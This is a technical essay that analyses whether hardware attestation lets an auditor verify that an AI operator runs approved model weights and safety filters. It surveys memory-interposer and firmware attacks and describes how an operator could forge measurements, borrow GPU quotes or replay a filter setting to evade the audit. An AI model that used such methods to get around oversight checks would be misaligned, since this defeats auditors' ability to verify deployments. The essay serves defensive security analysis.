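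That advice was out of date within weeks. On October 28, much the same team disclosed TEE.fail, which works on DDR5 and again uses off-the-shelf electronics, priced by The Hacker News (2025) at under $1,000. *TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026) reports tests on fifth-generation Intel Xeon and AMD Zen 5 servers. Intel's notice also lists fourth-generation Xeon and Xeon 6 processors as affected.

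On the Intel machine, Chuang and colleagues extracted the PCK itself after observing just one signing operation. The machine had the status "UpToDate", the best result Intel's firmware version check can give. The researchers then certified their own attestation keys and signed quotes for software running with no protection. They also passed Nvidia's GPU attestation with evidence from someone else's computer.

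One of their demonstrations resembles the auditor's problem. BuilderNet, part of the Ethereum cryptocurrency's infrastructure, has independent operators run its software inside TDX so that users don't have to trust the operators. Chuang and colleagues showed that an operator could extract the system's secrets and trade ahead of users without being detected.

The attack equipment could observe only one of the server's sixteen or more memory channels. The attack also required physical access and full control of the operating system, both of which the operator in the running example has.

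The $1,000 covers equipment but not expertise. Chuang and colleagues, who specialize in this kind of work, say that computer hobbyists could mount the attack, but a company without such specialists would probably need outside help and a lot of time.

The interposer only reads, so stealing the key need not change the server. The operator can remove the device, put the machine back in its rack and use the copied key from then on. An inspector who opens the server a year later may find nothing wrong. If the theft is discovered, the auditor has to doubt every quote the key has signed since the operator first had the chance to copy it, and may not know when that was.

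### AMD keeps its key somewhere else

TEE.fail extracted attestation keys from Intel's servers but not from AMD's. AMD's processors sign their attestation reports on a separate small core within the chip, the AMD Secure Processor, and an interposer on the memory bus cannot read that core's internal storage.

Chuang and colleagues took signing keys from OpenSSL, a widely used cryptographic library, while it ran constant-time code inside a confidential virtual machine on the AMD server. The server had AMD's newest defense, ciphertext hiding, which stops the hypervisor from reading a virtual machine's encrypted memory. It blocks only reads that go through the processor, so the interposer could still see the ciphertext.

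This result matters to the auditor even though AMD's attestation key stayed secret. Users rely on the public key p in the quote to know that they have reached the attested machine, and the matching private key is in the virtual machine's memory. If OpenSSL signs with that private key, it is the kind of key that the researchers extracted. An operator with a copy could present a genuine quote from the attested machine and then answer users' connections from a different one. Sakurai likewise says an attacker would need to steal either this private key or the attestation key to hijack a properly bound connection.

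Other researchers have extracted AMD's attestation secrets by different routes, at least from older chips. Shen and Qin (2026), in *Insecure Despite Proven Updated*, explain how AMD derives its keys. The chip contains a secret root seed. For version v of a given layer of firmware, where v runs from 0 to 255, the chip computes

s(v) = H(H(… H(root seed) …)), with 255 − v applications of the hash function H

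and derives the signing key from the result. Newer firmware has a higher v and so fewer hashes. A thief who steals the secret for version 10 can hash it once more to get version 9, but cannot run the hash backwards to get version 11. When AMD fixes a firmware bug, it can therefore raise the version number, and an auditor who insists on the new version will reject any key stolen through the old bug.

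All of this depends on the root seed staying secret, because anyone who has it can compute the keys for every version, including versions AMD has not released yet. Shen and Qin extracted the seed from EPYC Milan, the first generation of AMD server chips to support SEV-SNP, using software alone, without an interposer. They needed only the control over the host's software and firmware that any owner has. Earlier researchers had obtained comparable secrets from AMD's Zen 1, Zen 2 and Zen 3 chips (Milan is Zen 3) by physically disturbing the chip as it started up.

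AMD replied to Shen and Qin in April 2026 that an internal expert saw no need for action, since the attack starts from a vulnerability that AMD had already disclosed. This should not reassure an auditor, because AMD had relied on quotes to expose any machine still running the old firmware, and a thief with the root seed can forge the part of a quote that reports the firmware version. Shen and Qin propose changes to the boot code and to the circuits that store the seed, but neither can be changed in chips already made. An auditor would do best to refuse all quotes from Milan processors.

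Shen and Qin's survey of earlier attacks lists no theft of the attestation key from a later AMD generation. Recent AMD chips therefore have a better published record of keeping that key secret than Intel's chips do. But the record is short, and AMD does not document how it protects the seed.

### What could be repaired

The most complete repair would be to randomize the encryption again. The processor would compute the tweak from the address and a value r that changes with every write, T = E(K₂, a ‖ r), so the third write in the example would no longer match the first. The processor would have to store each r to decrypt the data later, and fetch it on every read. If r were 8 bytes for every 64 bytes of data, for example, storing it would take an extra 128 gigabytes per terabyte.

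Chips that customers already own can't get this repair, because microcode updates cannot change the encryption engine. Newer processors have not fixed the problem so far, and Intel lists Xeon 6 as affected. Some Intel chips offer a cryptographic integrity mode, which attaches a 28-bit check value to every 64 bytes so the processor can detect altered data. Intel gives that mode the same "partial" rating for confidentiality, because an observer on the bus doesn't alter any data. Sakurai wrote in September 2026 that it is unrealistic to wait for a hardware fix, partly because Intel discontinued the older SGX for reasons that included performance.

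Software can supply some of the missing randomness. Intel suggests that programs put random values into the spare space of a sensitive block, or combine the data with a random value before writing it. Programs need a new value for every write, because adding randomness once only makes the dictionary longer. Intel mentions the extra storage required but gives no figures. If a program filled half of each 16-byte block with fresh random bits, its sensitive data would take up twice the space, and two writes of the same data would have a one in 2⁶⁴ chance of producing the same ciphertext.

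The first premise requires doubling the memory only of the code that handles the PCK and the attestation key, not of a whole virtual machine, which would be impractical. Intel writes both of the enclaves that contain this code. Chuang and colleagues object that securing these enclaves is not enough. They took a key directly from the enclave of Secret Network, a system for private contracts on a blockchain, without touching Intel's enclaves. The objection is decisive for a network that stores its users' secrets in memory, but weaker for an auditor, who mainly needs the signing keys and the private half of p to stay secret. The operator could be required to use a hardened cryptographic library for p, and the measurement would show whether it had.

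I think this is the most promising repair for hardware already in use, though it would be fragile. The programmer has to protect every copy of the secret, including temporary ones that the compiler creates, and missing one could expose the secret. Auditors would also have to reject quotes from the older, unprotected enclaves, and Intel would have to issue new keys, since an operator may have copied the existing ones.

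### Revoking and replacing keys

Intel can withdraw a PCK certificate by adding it to a revocation list, which an auditor's software should consult when it checks a quote. TEE.fail tested this process when it ran a public bot that produced fake quotes with a genuine Intel key. Intel notified verifiers that it had updated its lists and asked them to download copies issued after 2 p.m. Pacific time on November 9, twelve days after the disclosure. Software with an older copy, including the sample verification tool that came with the bot, would continue to accept the bot's quotes.

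Intel requires production systems to store these lists locally, and under its setup guide each list is valid for 30 days. An auditor who downloaded a list just before the update could therefore have accepted the bot's forgeries until December 9, six weeks after the disclosure, while following Intel's rules. Auditors can easily shorten this delay by refreshing the list before each check.

A more serious weakness of revocation is that it depends on somebody reporting the theft. The bot announced itself publicly, but an operator that had stolen a key to deceive an auditor would tell nobody, and a quote signed with the copied key looks just like one signed in the chip. Revocation therefore limits the damage only from thefts that become known.

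Intel also has a procedure, called TCB recovery, for replacing keys across whole families of processors. (TCB stands for trusted computing base, the parts of a system that must work correctly for it to be secure.) After fixing a vulnerability, Intel issues new PCK certificates for machines with the corrected firmware, and updated reference data that marks the others as out of date. According to Intel's *Platform Security Guidance*, verifiers on the early setting can use the new data from the day of disclosure, but those on the standard setting receive it twelve months later. For the round that began on February 10, 2026, they will not receive it until February 10, 2027. An auditor should choose the early setting, because otherwise an operator could go on using a publicly known flaw for a year.

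TCB recovery has a mixed record. *How Stuff Gets eXposed*, a study of attacks on SGX, examined Secret Network and the film player PowerDVD and found that Intel's update mechanisms had not kept either secure in practice. Against an interposer, TCB recovery has the further problem that no corrected firmware exists. If Intel issued every server a new PCK, the operator could extract it in the same way as the last one. Intel's table of recovery rounds, which runs to February 2026, has no entry for TEE.fail.

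New keys are useful if the operator has no chance to steal them. Intel's servers have an SGX Factory Reset function, after which the machine must register with Intel again. Sakurai suggests that organizations use it when they deploy a server, to clear anything an earlier owner could use to forge quotes. In *How to recover trust in Intel TDX platform*, a question on Intel's support forum, Elod asks whether a reset, a physical inspection and a lock on the machine would together guarantee a clean key if somebody had extracted a second-hand processor's key months or years before the sale. As of November 2025, the question had no replies.

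The idea seems sound in principle. The auditor would inspect the server, watch the reset and the new registration, record the new certificate, and seal the machine before the operator could be alone with it. Unless Intel revoked the old certificate, quotes signed with the old key would still verify, so the auditor would have to accept only the certificate it had recorded. The new key would be as trustworthy as the seal. If the operator managed to open the server for a day without leaving a trace, the auditor would not know that the machine needed another reset.

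## Whether the measurement stays true of what is in memory

A quote can be false even if every signing key has stayed inside its chip. Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP both keep a virtual machine's launch measurement, the hash of its initial contents, in a record in main memory. The chip signs whatever value is there, so an operator who can change the record beforehand can get a genuine signature on a false measurement. The operator can also change the software after startup, which the quote will not show. The auditor's second premise, that the measurement is true and stays true, therefore depends on whether the processor can detect tampering with its memory.

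### Confidentiality, integrity and freshness

Suppose the approved inference program includes a safety filter and keeps a one-bit setting in memory. The setting starts "off", and the program switches it to "on" once the filter has loaded.

If the memory is confidential, the operator cannot read the setting. Encryption is supposed to keep it confidential, but TEE.fail showed that the deterministic encryption in today's servers does so imperfectly.

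If the memory has integrity protection, the operator cannot replace the setting with something the processor never wrote. Encryption alone doesn't prevent this. Without the key, the operator cannot choose the new value, because anything it writes will decrypt to noise, but that noise has an even chance of flipping any given bit.

If the memory has freshness, the processor always reads the latest value of the setting. Without freshness, the operator can save the ciphertext of "off" during startup, wait for the program to write "on", and then put the old ciphertext back. The processor decrypts it without error and reads "off". The operator needs no key, because the processor itself wrote that ciphertext at that address.

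*AMD SEV-SNP* (2026), a primer on the technology, lists four ways a hypervisor can interfere with memory it cannot decrypt. It can overwrite the memory with random bytes, replay old ciphertext, switch an address to a different piece of physical memory, or make two addresses share one piece. AMD's two earlier versions had no defense against any of these. SEV-SNP blocks them with the ownership table described earlier (AMD's Reverse Map Table), but only when the interference goes through the processor.

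### Codes, counters and a hash tree

Cryptographers have known for decades how to protect memory from someone who controls the wires. Processors read and write main memory in lines of 64 bytes. For each line, the processor can compute a message authentication code, a short tag that nobody without the secret key can produce. It stores the tag with the line and checks it on every read. *MGX* (2020), a paper on protecting the memory of accelerators, gives a standard form, which in simplified notation is

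tag = H(k, C ‖ a ‖ v)

where k is the secret key, C the encrypted line, a its address, and v a version number that increases with every write. Random bytes will fail the check. So will a valid line that the operator has copied from elsewhere, because the address is part of the tag.

The version number is meant to stop replays, since an old tag does not match a new version number. But the processor has to keep a version number for every line, and these are far too many to fit on the chip. If it keeps them in main memory, the operator can restore an old line along with its old tag and version number, and the check will pass.

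A hash tree solves this. The processor groups the version numbers in eights and gives each group a tag and a version number of its own. It then groups those version numbers in eights, and so on, until one group remains, which it keeps on the chip. To replay a line, the operator would also have to replay every version number above it, including those on the chip, which it can't reach. Tinfoil's hash tree for model weights on disk works on the same principle. The weights never change, so an auditor can record that tree's root in advance, whereas a tree over working memory changes with every write.

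In early designs, the tree covered all of memory. According to *Streamlining Integrity Tree Updates for Secure Persistent Non-Volatile Memory* (2020), Rogers and colleagues then observed that the tree only needs to cover the version numbers, because a tag that includes the current version number already proves that the data is current. Client SGX, the version for desktops and laptops, used a similar tree.

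### What the tree costs for a terabyte

A terabyte is 2⁴⁰ bytes, or 2³⁴ lines of 64 bytes, about 17 billion. With 8 bytes per tag, the tags take up 12.5 percent of the memory, or 128 gigabytes. Eleven levels of an eight-way tree cover 8¹¹ = 2³³ lines, which is half of what is needed, so the tree must have twelve. If each version number also takes 8 bytes, the tree occupies

1/8 + 1/64 + 1/512 + … ≈ 1/7

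of the protected memory, or about 146 gigabytes. Tags and tree together use more than a quarter of the terabyte.

The lost speed is harder to accept than the lost space. In the worst case, reading one line also requires fetching its tag and eleven groups of version numbers, which makes thirteen memory accesses instead of one. Processors reduce this by keeping recently checked groups in a cache on the chip, and a check can stop when it reaches a cached group. Caching works much better for a small tree. Client SGX protected at most 128 megabytes, which takes a tree of seven levels, and all the levels above the lowest fit in 2.3 megabytes. For a terabyte, a cache of 293 megabytes would hold only the fourth level from the bottom and those above it. A read from a random address would still take five accesses, and the tree would compete with the customer's own programs for the cache.

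Designers have tried flatter trees. With 64 version numbers in each group, a terabyte needs only six levels. But if a group must still fit in one 64-byte line, each number has at most one byte and runs out after 256 writes. The processor must then renumber that part of memory and compute new tags for it. *SecDDR* (2022), which proposes an alternative, says such trees have had limited success and calls the overhead a major obstacle to the commercial adoption of complete memory protection.

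Intel, AMD and Arm all gave up the tree when they moved confidential computing to servers. De Meulemeester, Wilke and colleagues (2025), in *BadRAM*, compare the resulting designs:

| Design | Covers a server's whole memory | Integrity | Freshness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intel SGX, client version | No | Yes | Yes |
| Intel SGX, server version | Yes | No | No |
| Intel TDX | Yes | Yes, but see below | No |
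| AMD SEV-SNP | Yes | No | No |
| Arm CCA | Yes | No | No |

The entry for TDX depends on how the operator sets up the server. *Intel TDX Demystified* (2023) describes two modes. The default mode, logical integrity, stores one extra bit with each line to mark whether it belongs to a confidential virtual machine. If other software overwrites the line, the processor detects the change at the next read and rejects the line. Cryptographic integrity adds a 28-bit tag, which random data would match about once in 268 million tries. A failed guess can shut down TDX on the whole processor. Neither mode uses a tree, so the processor accepts an old line if it comes with its old tag.

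### BadRAM, Battering RAM and DDRop

Three attacks published since December 2024 exploit these gaps. Each requires control of the server's software and some physical access.

BadRAM makes two addresses point to the same memory. The processor guards the memory under one address, and the attacker changes it through the other. De Meulemeester and colleagues used this to break SEV-SNP's attestation with about $10 of equipment and one-time access to a memory module. SecurityWeek adds that the attacker can tamper with encrypted data, replay it, and manipulate the ownership table.

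AMD treated BadRAM as a fixable bug. Its bulletin *Undermining Integrity Features of SEV-SNP with Memory Aliasing* (AMD, 2024) rates the problem medium severity and lists firmware that checks for doubled addresses when the server starts. The attestation report now includes a bit that shows whether this check has finished and found no doubled addresses. An auditor can reject any report without the bit set. Intel's servers already made such a check.

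A check at startup doesn't help if the memory changes its behavior afterwards. Battering RAM, which much the same team published in autumn 2025, uses an interposer that does nothing unusual while the server starts. Later, according to the researchers quoted in The Hacker News (2025), it begins to redirect protected addresses, which lets an attacker corrupt or replay encrypted memory. The attack works on the server version of SGX and on SEV-SNP, and the interposer costs $50, according to SecurityWeek. AMD's new bit doesn't reveal the attack, because it accurately records the result of a check made before the interference began. KU Leuven, the Belgian university where several of the researchers work, concluded that the hardware remained exposed despite the vendors' software fixes.

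Battering RAM works only on DDR4 memory, because DDR5's redesigned commands block its method of redirecting addresses. For almost a year, no published interposer attack could change what a DDR5 server had in memory (TEE.fail worked on DDR5 but only observed memory traffic). *DDRop* (De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues, 2026) presented one in September. Its interposer stops chosen writes from reaching memory, so the old contents stay in place and the processor later reads them as current. This breaks freshness, and encryption doesn't help because the stale data decrypts correctly.

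The parts for one DDRop interposer cost $159, not counting assembly or design. Installation takes minutes, and the attack then runs entirely in software. The interposer runs at full DDR5 speed, whereas earlier DDR5 interposers had to slow the memory down, which made them easier to notice. The attack works against TDX, SEV-SNP, and the server version of SGX. According to The Hacker News' *New DDRop Attack Breaks Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP Confidential Computing* (2026), the researchers call it the first attack of its kind to break the integrity of a fully updated TDX system.

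On TDX, the stale data can include the tables that determine which memory a virtual machine may access. The researchers used this to let their own virtual machine access memory that TDX reserves for its internal records, and obtained two results relevant to the auditor's premise.

In one attack, researchers switched another confidential virtual machine into debug mode, which lets the hypervisor read and write its memory. They then restored the original record, and the machine's attestation status had not changed. An operator could use this access to let the approved software start and be measured accurately, then interfere with it later. The attack works only under logical integrity. The attacker's virtual machine and the victim's use different encryption keys, so the attacker's changes are noise to the victim, and the 28-bit tag would expose them.

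The other result is worse for the auditor. The researchers ran a virtual machine with software of their choice and overwrote its launch measurement with the measurement of a trusted one. TDX then signed a valid report containing the false value. De Meulemeester and colleagues list this forgery as possible under both logical and cryptographic integrity. Cryptographic integrity, the stronger mode, doesn't prevent it because the rogue machine changes its own record under its own key. The tag is meant to show that the processor wrote the data, which is true here.

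The launch measurement covers only the first software to load, which then measures what loads next. If the launch measurement is false, the later ones are also unreliable, because rogue software can record the hashes of the approved kernel and of the command line containing the approved root hash without loading either.

### How this differs from a stolen key

In the running example, the operator could start a virtual machine that serves a compressed model and have it report the measurement of the approved software. The nonce and certificate chain would be correct, and the public key p would be genuine, since it belongs to the machine that answers the users. An auditor who ties users' connections to quotes would find that everything matched.

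Several precautions against stolen keys don't work here. A list of accepted processors doesn't help, because the quote comes from a processor on the list. Revoking the key doesn't help either, because nobody has copied it, and if Intel issued the server a new key, the server would sign the same false measurement with it.

However, the operator has to leave evidence in the machine. A stolen key works from any laptop after the interposer is removed, but DDRop's board sits between the processor and a memory module, and removing it means unplugging the module, which would crash the server and end the virtual machine with the false measurement. To keep up the deception, the operator has to leave the board in place or put it back each time it restarts the service. An inspector who arrives without warning could therefore find the board, unless the operator has also used its access to copy a key.

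The operator also needs a board in every server that reports a false measurement. A thousand boards would cost about $159,000 in parts, which is trivial for a company with a thousand eight-GPU servers. But the technicians who maintain those servers would have to keep quiet about the boards.

### Flaws that need no extra hardware

An owner also controls the hypervisor and the BIOS, the firmware that prepares the server before the operating system loads. In the past few years, researchers have repeatedly broken SEV-SNP's memory protection with that control alone. *CacheWarp*, a 2024 attack, returned parts of a virtual machine's memory to an earlier state, so freshness can fail without physical tampering. *StackWarp*, by Zhang, Hornetz and colleagues, broke integrity by manipulating the pointer a program uses to keep track of its working data.

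The most relevant attacks for an auditor target the server's setup of its ownership table. The table is too large to keep on the chip, so it sits in main memory, where it can protect itself only once it is complete. Until then, other mechanisms have to guard it. *RMPocalypse* (2025) found a gap in those mechanisms that let a hostile hypervisor change eight bytes of the table. This was enough to disable the whole table's protection on all three generations of AMD processors with SEV-SNP, and to forge attestation. In April 2026, researchers at ETH Zurich disclosed Fabricked, which Tom's Hardware describes as another software-only way to read and write protected memory and forge attestation reports, with a 100 percent success rate.

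Mior, an attack made public in November 2026, targets the same step. It passes the security processor's startup checks while leaving critical memory protections uninitialized (*Mior*, 2026). Khandelwal (2026) reports in *New Mior and Skyfall Attacks Let Rogue Cloud Hosts Steal Secrets* that the researchers turned on debugging in a protected virtual machine in all 1,000 attempts. In another test, they copied the measurement of a harmless virtual machine into a malicious one, and the security processor signed it. They needed control of the hypervisor and the BIOS, and a plug-in device such as a graphics card, all of which an AI operator has.

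The researchers tested Mior on one Zen 5 processor, AMD's latest generation at the time, and think Zen 3 and Zen 4 may also be affected. They point out that AMD's threat model explicitly treats the BIOS as untrusted. AMD therefore can't dismiss Mior as out of scope, as it did the interposer attacks.

New firmware can't add a hash tree to existing chips, but it can protect them against Mior. AMD lists a fixed version of the SEV firmware dated August 12, 2026, and planned to send server makers an update for the rest of the platform in December. The auditor can enforce the SEV update by raising the minimum firmware version it accepts, unless the operator has stolen the chip's root seed.

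Timing is the harder problem, because every AMD quote is open to doubt from the day a researcher or the operator finds such a flaw until the auditor starts to reject the old firmware. If the auditor rejected it early, honest operators whose server maker has not delivered the update would also fail. RMPocalypse, Fabricked and Mior came out within about 13 months, and Khandelwal notes that the fix for Fabricked did not stop Mior. An auditor should expect more such flaws and treat a passing quote from an AMD server as provisional. The auditor could keep old quotes with their firmware versions to know which ones to question when the next flaw appears.

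Skyfall, disclosed the same week as Mior, matters less to an auditor because it leaks data from protected virtual machines but doesn't forge measurements. But researchers used it to recover a disk-encryption key from a test machine, and an operator might be able to recover the private key behind p the same way.

### What would be enough

A hash tree over all of main memory, with its root on the chip, would stop all three hardware attacks, because the processor would detect a dropped or replayed write when it next read that data. The tree would not stop Mior, which abuses the security processor's startup procedure, so the auditor would still need sound firmware.

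A smaller tree, covering only the address tables and the virtual machine's control records, could protect the launch measurement with much less overhead. The attacker in DDRop uses stale address tables to undermine that measurement. For a terabyte of memory in 2-megabyte pages, at 8 bytes per page, the table is only 4 megabytes long, and an eight-way tree over it needs six levels. With the more common 4-kilobyte pages, the table would be 2 gigabytes and the tree would need nine levels. Such a tree should ensure that the measurement is true when the chip signs it, but the operator could still make it untrue later by replaying the program's own data, such as the filter setting. As far as the published documentation shows, no vendor has offered this compromise, which would require new hardware.

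The model weights are the easiest part to protect, despite their size. Version numbers distinguish newer data from older data, and weights don't change while the model is serving users, so one number kept on the chip could cover all of them. The processor would then need tags but no tree. *MGX* aims for near-zero overhead on accelerators, the chips, including GPUs, that do most of the computation with weights.

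Another approach protects the wires instead of the contents. *SecDDR* discusses channels on which the processor and the memory module authenticate each other, which can stop replays without a tree. Such a channel would protect against an interposer, but the auditor would also have to trust the module and its maker, and an owner with a laboratory could open the module and attack the memory behind the protected connection. Manufacturers can also put the memory in the same package as the processor, as GPU makers do, which makes the wires short and very hard to reach. De Meulemeester and colleagues call this inflexible and limited in size, which is a serious drawback for a server that needs a terabyte.

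AMD and Intel treat interposer attacks as out of scope, so a remedy for the memory in today's servers seems unlikely. TechRadar reported after Battering RAM that a fix would probably need new hardware. Google has a different reason to want memory integrity checks: Rowhammer, a fault in which heavy use of one row of memory flips bits in neighboring rows. Google says in *Supporting Rowhammer research to protect the DRAM ecosystem* that encryption without cryptographic integrity offers no valuable defense, and that practical solutions need more research.

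In October 2026, Intel announced that it will drop SGX after its next server processors, support existing SGX machines into the early 2030s, and expand TDX, according to Tom's Hardware's *Intel to phase out SGX after Xeon Diamond Rapids*. The article highlights two additions to TDX, trusted connections to devices and quantum-resistant cryptography, neither of which would detect a dropped write. But SGX enclaves currently sign TDX quotes, so Intel will need another place to sign them. If it moves the signing keys out of main memory, as AMD has done, an interposer could no longer read them there, though the chip could still sign a false measurement.

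## Whether the attested GPU is the one doing the work

The eight GPUs do nearly all of a language model's arithmetic, so a secret processor key and sound memory are not enough. The auditor's third premise is that these GPUs are the ones that attested and that they are working only for the attested virtual machine.

### What a GPU signs

Nvidia burns a Device Identity Key into each GPU during manufacture and certifies it, much as Intel and AMD do for their processors. Nvidia publishes little about how the GPU uses this key. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (Gu, Valdez et al., 2025) reconstructs the H100's design from patents, open-source drivers and intercepted traffic between the GPU and its software. When the GPU starts, code in read-only memory checks that the firmware carries Nvidia's signature. The GPU then derives an attestation key from a secret fused into the chip and hashes of the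 firmware, so changing the firmware changes the key. The identity key signs the attestation key's certificate, and a chain of five certificates leads to Nvidia's root.

The attestation key signs the GPU's own quote, which contains 64 records, each with a hash of some piece of firmware or configuration. A verifier compares the hashes with reference values Nvidia publishes for each driver and firmware version. It also checks with an Nvidia server whether the company has revoked any of the certificates.

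Red Hat (2026) tells customers that the startup check ensures that the device's owner has not tampered with the firmware. This is fair if the owner has only written altered firmware to the GPU's board, because the GPU won't run code without Nvidia's signature. But the check can't ensure this if the owner attacks the circuits that perform it.

A failed attestation check does not always mean tampering, so an auditor should consider innocent causes before accusing an operator. On some Hopper GPUs (the generation that includes the H100), technicians can repair faulty memory by permanently disabling one channel. Nvidia has warned that this repair changes the measurements and can make attestation fail with certain driver versions.

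The 64 records don't cover the model's weights, so a genuine H100 with current firmware produces the same measurements whichever weights it holds. The auditor learns about the weights only from the processor's quote, which covers the software that checks them. The auditor then has to rely on that software to send the weights to a genuine GPU.

### The encrypted session

The Nvidia driver inside the confidential virtual machine opens a session with the GPU using SPDM, a standard protocol for authenticating devices. The driver and the GPU agree on a shared secret and derive 44 keys from it for different kinds of traffic. Neither can access the other's protected memory, so they exchange data through a bounce buffer, an area of unprotected memory where the sender writes encrypted data for the receiver to read.

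In confidential mode, the GPU also blocks most access from the host. Gu and colleagues tested this by reading all 4.2 million addresses in the H100's main window of control registers. About 333,000 returned a nonzero value in normal mode, compared with 1,042 in confidential mode. Nvidia does not document what those 1,042 are for.

The driver encrypts the commands it sends to the GPU's control processor during the session, but not the pointers that track each command's place in the queue. Gu and colleagues found that someone who controls the host could change these pointers to repeat, reorder or skip commands, which they call a partial loss of integrity. They did not use this to substitute a different model. To do that, the operator would have to encrypt new weights under a session key. The virtual machine keeps its copies of those keys in the CPU's memory, so the session is only as secure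 as the CPU side.

With eight GPUs, the auditor also has to consider NVLink, the fast connection Nvidia's GPUs use to exchange intermediate results. Nertney and Mandakolathur state that this traffic is unencrypted in the eight-GPU mode for Hopper but encrypted on Blackwell, the next generation. The trial with GLM-5.1 used H200s, which are Hopper chips. An owner who could alter the signals on those links could change the model's answers without touching the weights, though they would have to tamper with very fast connections on the circuit board in real time. An auditor who has a choice should ask for Blackwell because it encrypts these links.

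### How the GPU's quote reaches the auditor

A GPU has no network connection of its own, so software on the CPU has to fetch its attestation report and forward it. Nvidia's *Building a Zero-Trust Architecture for Confidential AI Factories* describes a procedure in which an agent inside the confidential virtual machine collects the CPU's quote and the GPU's report and sends both to an outside verification service.

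In simplified form, the auditor receives

Q_CPU = Sign_CPU(M ‖ n ‖ p)

Q_GPU = Sign_GPU(F ‖ n)

where F is the GPU's list of firmware and configuration hashes, and M, n and p are the measurement, nonce and public key from before. The two quotes share only the nonce, which the auditor sent and anyone can copy. Nothing in the GPU's quote identifies the processor it is connected to.

A genuine quote from the processor shows that the virtual machine is running the approved software, which accepts a GPU's quote only through its own encrypted session with that GPU. The virtual machine can therefore identify the GPU it is using. The auditor relies on the virtual machine's report of this, and has no reason to believe it unless the processor's quote is genuine.

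Some designs put the GPU's report inside the processor's quote. *Decentralized Compute on Untrusted Hardware Using Intel TDX and Encrypted CVMs* (2026) places it in a field that the virtual machine can fill with arbitrary data, so that Intel's signature covers both. This stops an operator from swapping the GPU's report on its way to the auditor. But someone with a stolen Intel key can also fill in that field.

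### A borrowed GPU quote

TEE.fail showed that a forged processor quote can defeat GPU attestation. Chuang and colleagues attacked dstack, Phala Network's kit for running software in TDX. They forged the TDX quote with a key they had extracted from an Intel server, then presented an Nvidia attestation from a different computer as their own. Two applications built on dstack, one for hosting programming notebooks and one for chatting with a language model, passed Nvidia's attestation while their workloads ran without any TEE protection.

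The operator in the running example could do the same. It would keep genuine GPUs in confidential mode in a machine that never serves the public. When the auditor sent a nonce, the operator would pass it to those GPUs, collect fresh quotes and attach them to a forged processor quote for the approved software. Meanwhile, it would serve a compressed model from other GPUs with confidential mode off. The GPU certificates would be valid and the firmware current, because the quotes would come from unmodified hardware.

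SecurityWeek reported that the stolen keys can be used to compromise Nvidia's GPU confidential computing. This is true of the protection a customer receives, but the attack didn't require breaking into a GPU. Chuang and colleagues borrowed a GPU that signed an accurate statement about itself, and they did not extract its key or forge its measurements. They broke the link between the two quotes, so the auditor could no longer infer that the GPU behind one was working for the virtual machine behind the other. If Nvidia revoked the borrowed GPU's certificate, the operator could borrow another.

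Every GPU has its own identity certificate, so the auditor can make borrowing harder by recording which eight GPUs belong to the server and rejecting quotes from any others. But the operator could still run the listed GPUs in confidential mode with a virtual machine that loads the wrong weights. The GPUs would attest accurately and do all the work, so the third premise would be true, yet the auditor's conclusion about the model would still be false.

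The GPU does not appear to guard against this. In Gu and colleagues' account of the H100, a verifier inside the virtual machine checks the GPU, and the user then decides whether to mark it as ready for work, so rogue software could skip the check. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) states that the GPU releases its session keys only after the attestation chain validates, which might suggest, contrary to that account, that the GPU checks the processor.

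The operator may not need a stolen key for this version of the fraud. DDRop and Mior can each make a genuine processor sign a false measurement, and the operator could pair the resulting quote with genuine quotes from the server's own GPUs. This matters most on AMD servers, because TEE.fail did not extract their attestation keys.

### Memory inside the package

While in use, the weights are held in high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory chips in the same sealed package as the GPU. According to *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025), the H100 does not encrypt this memory, but Blackwell's B100 does. However, Nertney and Mandakolathur's white paper, which covers Blackwell, mentions new encryption only for NVLink and the connection to the processor. Until Nvidia confirms otherwise, an auditor should assume that the weights in HBM are unencrypted.

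Unlike main memory, HBM is not encrypted, but it is harder to reach. Main memory sits in sockets, where an owner can quickly fit an interposer such as DDRop's. HBM has no socket, so an attacker would have to open the package and probe wiring buried under protective layers. Gu and colleagues consider this technically challenging and very likely to destroy the chip. They exclude it from their threat model, consistent with Nvidia's exclusion of sophisticated physical attacks.

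Nvidia seems to rely on the package instead of encryption to protect stacked memory. Its RTX PRO 6000 Blackwell GPU, whose memory chips are outside the package, encrypts the traffic to them, according to Nvidia's release notes. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, a survey of 51 designs for TEEs on accelerators, likewise rate the physical threat to stacked memory as minimal and warn that attackers could probe memory chips mounted on the board. They based that rating on their judgment of how hard the memory is to reach, not on failed attempts to reach it.

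That judgment is less reassuring when the operator can afford to destroy chips, but how much less depends on the operator's aim. The operator gains nothing by reading HBM, since it already has the weights. To deceive the auditor, it would have to change the weights in a GPU that then keeps serving users. Practicing on spares would help, but each altered GPU would have to survive the final attempt, and a model spread across eight GPUs might require altering several. Forging the processor's quote is much cheaper than altering GPUs in this way.

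The GPU's identity key is a better target for a destructive attack, because the operator could throw the chip away and use the key to sign false GPU quotes on any computer. The key is in fuses that only a security processor inside the GPU can read, so an interposer on the memory bus would not reveal it.

Gu and colleagues' review of published attacks on Nvidia GPUs, the latest of which date from 2024, cites none that extracted an identity key or physically read or altered HBM. The attacks it does list have other aims:

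- In 2020 and 2021, two groups reconstructed AI models by monitoring memory and PCIe traffic. Encrypting that traffic has since made such attacks harder.
- A 2022 attack inferred what a GPU was doing from its electromagnetic emissions.
- Others exploited the GPU's caches, weaknesses in the isolation between users who share a GPU, or memory errors that let an attacker inject code.

Of these, code injection is the most relevant to the auditor because it could change what an attested GPU computes after startup. Gu and colleagues note that such attacks usually need direct access to the GPU from the victim's side, which an operator could get by breaking into the virtual machine or by leaving a weakness in the inference software.

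The review also cites no fault attack on the H100's startup. In a fault attack, an attacker disturbs the chip's power or timing to make it skip a check. Researchers have used this method to extract secrets from three generations of AMD processors, so an auditor should not assume that GPUs are immune. Nvidia's closed firmware and the price of a datacenter GPU may have discouraged researchers more than they would discourage an operator who already owns many of these GPUs.

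### Trusted I/O

Chip makers are working on a closer connection between processors and GPUs, called trusted I/O. Intel's version is TDX Connect, AMD's is SEV-TIO, and Nvidia is building support into Blackwell. All three use TDISP, a standard for how a confidential virtual machine accepts a device. A trusted component on the processor authenticates the GPU over SPDM, checks its measurements and passes the evidence to the virtual machine, which accepts or rejects the GPU. If the GPU is accepted, hardware at both ends encrypts the PCIe link, and the GPU can read and write the virtual machine's private memory directly.

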